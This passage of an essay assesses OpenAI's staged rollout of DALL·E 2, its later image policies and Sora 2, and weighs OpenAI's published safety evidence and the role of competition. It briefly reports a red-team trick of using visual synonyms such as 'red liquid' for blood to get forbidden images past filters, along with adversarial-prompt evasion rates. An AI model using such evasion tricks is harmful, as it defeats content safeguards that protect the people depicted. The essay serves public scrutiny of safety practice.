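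A fourth option was to allow only background edits. DALL·E's users already marked the area to replace, so OpenAI could have tried to block any edit that touched a person, along with all variations, which redraw the whole picture. That would have been enough for the family photographs and some of the film scenes. It also fits another of Casper and colleagues' principles, that developers should narrow what a system can do so that they can say more about its safety. But putting the colleague in the bar is a background edit, and changing where somebody appears to be can do as much damage as changing their face.

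OpenAI was probably right to lift the ban, given how many harmless uses it blocked, but lifting it for everyone at once is harder to defend. OpenAI had been adding users in steps since April and could have restored face uploads the same way, starting with the professionals or the few thousand people who had had the feature before. After a month, it would have had a count of complaints and false flags from people actually uploading faces.

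### OpenAI's rules in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has kept the consent rule since then but relaxed many of the restrictions around it. When GPT-4o's image generator came out in March 2025, users could edit photographs of real adults but not of real children. Software can roughly enforce a rule about age because age is visible in a face, and OpenAI trained a classifier to sort uploads into those with a realistic child, those with only realistic adults, and those with neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognized 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else.

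OpenAI lifted its ban on public figures, which dated from June 2022, at the same time. It had still been strengthening the ban for DALL·E 3 in 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that about 3,500 images in an early trial, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures, and OpenAI added further blocks as a result. With GPT-4o, it allowed images of adult public figures, subject to its rules on violence, erotic content and other matters, and let any who objected opt out. Jang explained that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect.

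Jang also mentioned that the model had previously refused requests such as making a person in a photograph heavier, which implied that being heavier was offensive. She was right that the edit isn't offensive in itself, but what is a joke when people edit their own picture may be cruel when they edit a classmate's. With a more permissive content filter, preventing cruel edits depends more on the consent rule.

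The written rules remain strict. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids editing a picture of a real person without their explicit consent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid reproducing anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights", which is close to the rule of September 2022. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are narrower, prohibiting the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They separately ban harassment, impersonation and intimate images made without consent. A friendly picture of a colleague that is obviously a cartoon, made without consent, might therefore satisfy the usage policies but break the service terms. The service terms are also hard to reconcile with the opt-out for public figures, since a politician who has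 not filled in the opt-out form has not thereby given express consent.

Of the safeguards OpenAI named in 2022, the filters have developed the most. They now check the prompt, the uploaded picture and the finished image, and the company publishes results. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes a test with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. The model's standard mode generated 3,112 images. Of these, 685 broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 658 (96.1%). In the mode that reasons before drawing, a much smaller share of the images broke the rules, but the safeguards caught only 87.5% of those that did.

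Later in the year the company added a check that examines the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts got an unsafe image past one new model's safeguards, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools, so even one harmful image in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

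The joint check should help when a picture and a prompt are each innocent but combine into something abusive. It would still allow the picture of the colleague in the bar, because that combination looks innocent too. If she saw the picture, she could more easily prove it was fake, because OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark and a record of origin to its images.

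## Ending the waitlist, and whether lessons learned explain the timing

On 28 September 2022, nine days after restoring face uploads, OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL·E, letting people sign up and use it immediately. OpenAI reported that more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, and that more than 100,000 of those users were sharing pictures and feedback on the chat service Discord. It was also testing an API, which would let other companies' software request images, with several customers. DALL·E stayed in beta at the same prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). Creative Bloq (2022) found people on social media who still couldn't get in because they got an error when they tried to sign up, or a notice that DALL·E was unavailable in their country.

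OpenAI said that learning from real use had improved its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today". It named the same improvements to filters and detection that it had cited for allowing face uploads.

The announcement ends with a timeline, but on OpenAI's live page every entry except September's is now a month early. The page lists the research preview in March, the beta in June and outpainting in July. In an archived copy, OpenAI (2022) gives April, July and August, which match the dates of the company's other posts. The cause is probably a technical fault, since the entries for earlier years have shifted too, and the first DALL·E now appears under December 2020. The error could mislead someone studying the order of events, because it puts the beta in the same month as the June change to the rules on faces. That change came four weeks before the beta, and OpenAI cited it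 as a reason for the beta.

OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), dated 3 November, reported more than 3 million users and over 4 million images a day. Both figures had roughly doubled since the waitlist ended five weeks earlier, on 28 September, so average use stayed at about 1.3 images per user per day. OpenAI added about 290,000 users a week during those five weeks, up from about 125,000 a week in the four weeks before.

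The API let developers build DALL·E into their own products. Microsoft was adding it to its Bing search engine and a new design app, and the fashion company CALA let customers generate clothing designs from text or uploaded pictures. OpenAI said the API incorporated the "trust & safety lessons" of serving 3 million people, and mentioned filters for hate symbols and gore. But the API made one of OpenAI's safeguards less direct. During the preview, OpenAI had deactivated users' accounts for confirmed violations. In an app built on the API, the OpenAI account belongs to the developer, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it would reach a person who misused the app.

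### The argument for opening in stages

OpenAI never set out its case for staged deployment as a formal argument, but its posts from 2022 contain the following steps:

1. Real use reveals failures that testing before release misses.
2. Starting with few users limits the harm those failures can do.
3. OpenAI fixed the failures it found.
4. Wider access was therefore safe enough.

To support this conclusion, a company that has fixed every failure it found also needs evidence of how many remain and a standard for how many are acceptable.

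OpenAI had good evidence that it could learn from real use, though most of it came from text models. In March 2022, a month before the preview, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described two years of selling access to GPT-3. The company had prepared for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

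The same post describes a safeguard that failed a test. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. In a pilot study of longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

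OpenAI's September announcement credits users with inspiring two product features, outpainting and collections (a way of organizing images), but OpenAI did not name any safety failure that the beta had exposed. The best example of a safety lesson from DALL·E 2's users remains the biased images they flagged during the preview, which OpenAI had already acted on in July.

Small stages limited harm during the preview, but that reasoning hardly applies to September, when OpenAI already had 1.5 million users and ending the waitlist only doubled that number in five weeks. The large user base helps OpenAI's case, because its staff had seen ten weeks of use by a varied public. That is far better evidence about the next 1.5 million people than employees and friends could have provided. The exception is face uploads, which had been available to most users for only nine days. A person whose picture had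 been misused might easily take longer than that to find out and complain.

The waitlist had some value as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues count the waiting period among ten measures OpenAI took against misuse. The waitlist let the company admit users more slowly if reviewers fell behind, and it presumably made a ban a harsher penalty, because a banned user might have to queue for another account. Most of the other measures, such as the filters and the bans, remained after September.

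The claim that OpenAI fixed what it found is harder to assess. OpenAI reported that in 2023, testers of an early version of DALL·E 3 could still get forbidden content by using visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. The red team had demonstrated this trick on DALL·E 2 more than a year earlier. DALL·E 3 was a new model, so this doesn't prove that the earlier fixes had failed on DALL·E 2, but it suggests that OpenAI had reduced the problem without solving it.

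The only standard OpenAI cited was its own confidence, as it had in July and Jang had in May. It had similarly ended the GPT-3 waitlist after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. That confidence may be well founded, but nobody outside the company can tell how bad the results would have had to be to delay the next step. A usable threshold might have been fewer than one violation per 10,000 shared images for four weeks in a row, measured in a random sample checked by people. OpenAI could have set such a figure in May and reported in September whether DALL·E had met it.

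### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's only published figures on violations for DALL·E 2 date from May and work out at fewer than about 15 confirmed cases per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. If users had downloaded or shared all of the 2 million images they made each day in September, the same rate would give:

2,000,000 × 0.00015 = 300

That is up to about 300 confirmed violations a day in September, and up to about 600 at November's volume. Reviewers would also have had to dismiss up to 700 false alarms a day in September, since about 70% of the flags in May were false alarms. The number of confirmed violations could have been much lower, because people don't keep every image and the filters may have improved. It could also have been higher, because the new users had less reason to behave well than the friends and employees whose use produced the May figure.

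Users made 3 million images in roughly the first six weeks of the preview, or about 70,000 a day. By late September they were making 28 times as many a day. To keep the daily number of violations constant, OpenAI would have had to cut the rate of violations per image by a factor of 28. It did not need to aim for that, since the benefits of DALL·E also grew with use, but a modest improvement in the filters would not have prevented a large increase in total violations.

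OpenAI gave no newer rate in its announcements of July, September or November 2022, or in the DALL·E 3 system card a year later. It had written in March 2022 that it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year". That remark concerned language models, as did OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, which asks developers to "publicly disclose lessons learned". But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, discussed the same principles in SuperDataScience's *SDS 597*, a podcast episode that also covered the release of DALL·E, so it is fair to apply them to DALL·E. OpenAI had flags and reviewers, and it had already published a figure it could update. It may have had good reasons not to, such as not wanting to reveal which attacks worked, but a single overall percentage would have revealed little about them.

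The DALL·E 3 system card shows what better evidence looks like. Before releasing that model in October 2023, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from a small trial, in which a few per cent of the images contained public figures, sometimes when nobody had asked for one by name. It added refusals by ChatGPT (through which people used DALL·E 3), a longer list of blocked names, and a classifier to check finished images. Then it tested the result in two ways. With 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, 2.5% of the early version's images contained one, and none of the release version's did. With 500 prompts from the trial that seemed likely to produce public figures, the outcomes for the release version were:

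- 0.7% produced a public figure.
- ChatGPT refused 33.8%.
- The image system blocked 29.0%.
- The remaining 36.5% produced an image without a public figure.

These tests are small. If OpenAI checked about 500 images and found no public figures, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 0.6%. And the second test has no result for the early version, so it shows how well the new system worked but not how much it had improved. Still, a reader can see what the trial revealed and whether the response helped, which isn't possible for DALL·E 2:

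| | DALL·E 2, end of the waitlist | DALL·E 3, public figures |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI learn? | It named no specific failure | Some images showed public figures, even without a request by name |
| What did it change? | "More robust" filters and new detection techniques | Refusals, a longer blocklist and a check on finished images |
| How did it show that the change worked? | It published no measurement | From 2.5% to none on artificial prompts; 0.7% on difficult real ones |
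| What result did it require before release? | It stated none | It stated none |

OpenAI also reported both detection and false-alarm rates for a DALL·E 3 classifier that detects sexual images. The original version often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To improve it, researchers pasted sexual images into innocent ones, covering a fifth of the area. They also pasted innocent images into innocent ones so that the classifier would not just learn to spot the pasting. Together with cleaner training data and a check of several parts of each picture, this raised the share of sexual images caught in the trial data from 73.5% to 93.9%. On a separate set, false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On 64 especially difficult pictures, the number caught rose from 1 to 50. OpenAI claimed this kind of improvement for DALL·E 2's filters in September 2022 but did not demonstrate it.

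In the 2023 card, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse for misinformation over the past year. This is the card's one piece of evidence that opening DALL·E 2 had turned out well, and it has some value because OpenAI had access to its users' prompts and images. But a single deceptive picture can spread widely without a large-scale operation, and OpenAI was still developing tools to recognize images from its newer model once they had left its site.

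### Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

By the time OpenAI ended the waitlist, people had other image generators to choose from. Midjourney, which people used through Discord, had opened to the public in July. According to Vice, its chief executive, David Holz, let everyone in for 24 hours on a Monday to test the servers, and a fully open beta followed on the Wednesday. VentureBeat dates this to mid-July, while The Decoder's *Midjourney* puts it in late July, a week after the DALL·E beta. Mid-July is more likely, because Vice's report still described paid access to DALL·E as a plan, and OpenAI announced its prices on 20 July.

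Stable Diffusion was a bigger challenge. The British startup Stability AI released it publicly on 22 August, five weeks before OpenAI dropped the waitlist. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing". People could download the model, run it on their own computer if it was powerful enough, and use it commercially. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* mentions a safety classifier that was on by default, but users could adjust it or, as Casper and colleagues point out, turn it off.

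Several observers concluded that OpenAI had fallen behind. On the day of the announcement, a user of the forum Hacker News wrote that DALL·E had "missed the boat" because its long waitlist had given rivals free exposure, and that charging for every attempt was a bad way to sell a creative tool. MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything* (2022) reported that over a million people had signed up for Stability AI's paid service in less than half the time DALL·E had needed. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #3*, Alberto Romero called the competitors "most likely a critical factor" in OpenAI's decision, though he still preferred DALL·E for editing and extending pictures. About ten days later, in the same publication's *An OpenAI Story*, he stated as fact, without citing new evidence, that pressure from Stability AI had prompted the change.

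The dates alone can't show why OpenAI ended the waitlist on 28 September, because they fit at least three explanations. OpenAI may have been reacting to Stable Diffusion, which was released on 22 August, a few weeks earlier. It may have been waiting for better filters, but it said only that it had improved them "in the past months", so we can't tell whether it opened DALL·E as soon as they were ready. Or paid credits may have made it affordable to serve everyone.

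Competition can't explain OpenAI's original plan to widen access. Sam Altman said in April that he hoped for a summer product, and in May The Decoder anticipated a larger rollout that summer, before either rival had opened. Altman later told MIT Technology Review that when the team first played with the new model in late 2021, "It was very clear that this was it—this was the product." He added that they never held a meeting about it. This weakens the case for competition as the main cause, but it also limits what the lessons can explain. If OpenAI already saw DALL·E 2 as a product before any outsider used it, the research preview could affect when it opened and under what rules, but probably not whether it opened.

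Some evidence suggests that competition influenced the pace. Brundage had said in April that some colleagues wanted DALL·E 2 released because others were catching up. The direction of OpenAI's changes also suggests this. In June, with no comparable rival open to the public, it tightened some rules and loosened another. From September, its main changes all loosened restrictions. It allowed face uploads, ended the waitlist and opened the API. But a company that was steadily solving its safety problems would also relax its rules towards the end, and these are only a handful of decisions. OpenAI has not published an internal threshold written before August or an example of a step it postponed because of a bad result, either of which would be much stronger evidence for its account.

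Stable Diffusion also gave OpenAI a reasonable safety argument for opening DALL·E, although the company did not make it. Once people could run an unfiltered generator at home, keeping them off a filtered one prevented less harm. Someone who wanted to make sexual images of a classmate had little reason to try to get around DALL·E's filters. Many people who would misuse a simple website would not install software, which limits the argument, but it still makes the September decision easier to defend than it would have been in July.

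Casper and colleagues would reply that OpenAI helped create this situation by showing others what was possible and publishing many of the details. Stability AI confirmed that DALL·E 2 was a principal source of inspiration for Stable Diffusion, which appeared less than five months after it. Casper and colleagues accept that such generators were probably inevitable, but object to how soon they came. It is difficult to say how much sooner they came because of DALL·E 2, given that Google had announced two image generators by the end of June.

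Stability AI had also released its model in stages, all within a few weeks. It gave Stable Diffusion to researchers first and said it had incorporated data from beta tests. A company can therefore say it learned from an earlier stage however quickly it moves, and the claim means little unless the company also says what it learned.

Altman defended the general approach on *On With Kara Swisher* after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He thought it was better to test products gradually while the stakes were relatively low. When Swisher asked why the stakes weren't already high, he replied that "relatively" was the key word and said OpenAI had become much more cautious about deployment as its systems grew more powerful. The DALL·E 3 card, published later that year, supports him at least on the quality of the evidence.

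### Sora 2

OpenAI returned to staged deployment on 30 September 2025 with Sora 2, a video generator that came with its own social app. According to the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI began with invitations and blocked uploads of all videos and of images showing photorealistic people. Real people could appear by registering their own likeness through a feature called cameo. OpenAI therefore launched Sora 2 with an image upload restriction that it had added to DALL·E 2 only in June 2022, more than two months into the preview, and paired it with a way to check consent.

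Sora's invitations did little to keep the first stage small. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said the app passed a million downloads in under five days, although it was available only in North America. DALL·E 2 had taken almost five months to reach a million users. OpenAI had blocked videos of living public figures who had not agreed to appear, but it allowed historical figures, and users soon made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, at the request of King's estate, the company paused depictions of him and said representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same. Two weeks later, it let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea join without an invitation for a limited time. Real use had exposed a gap in the rules within weeks, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument for staged deployment, but by then the app had been downloaded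 more than a million times.
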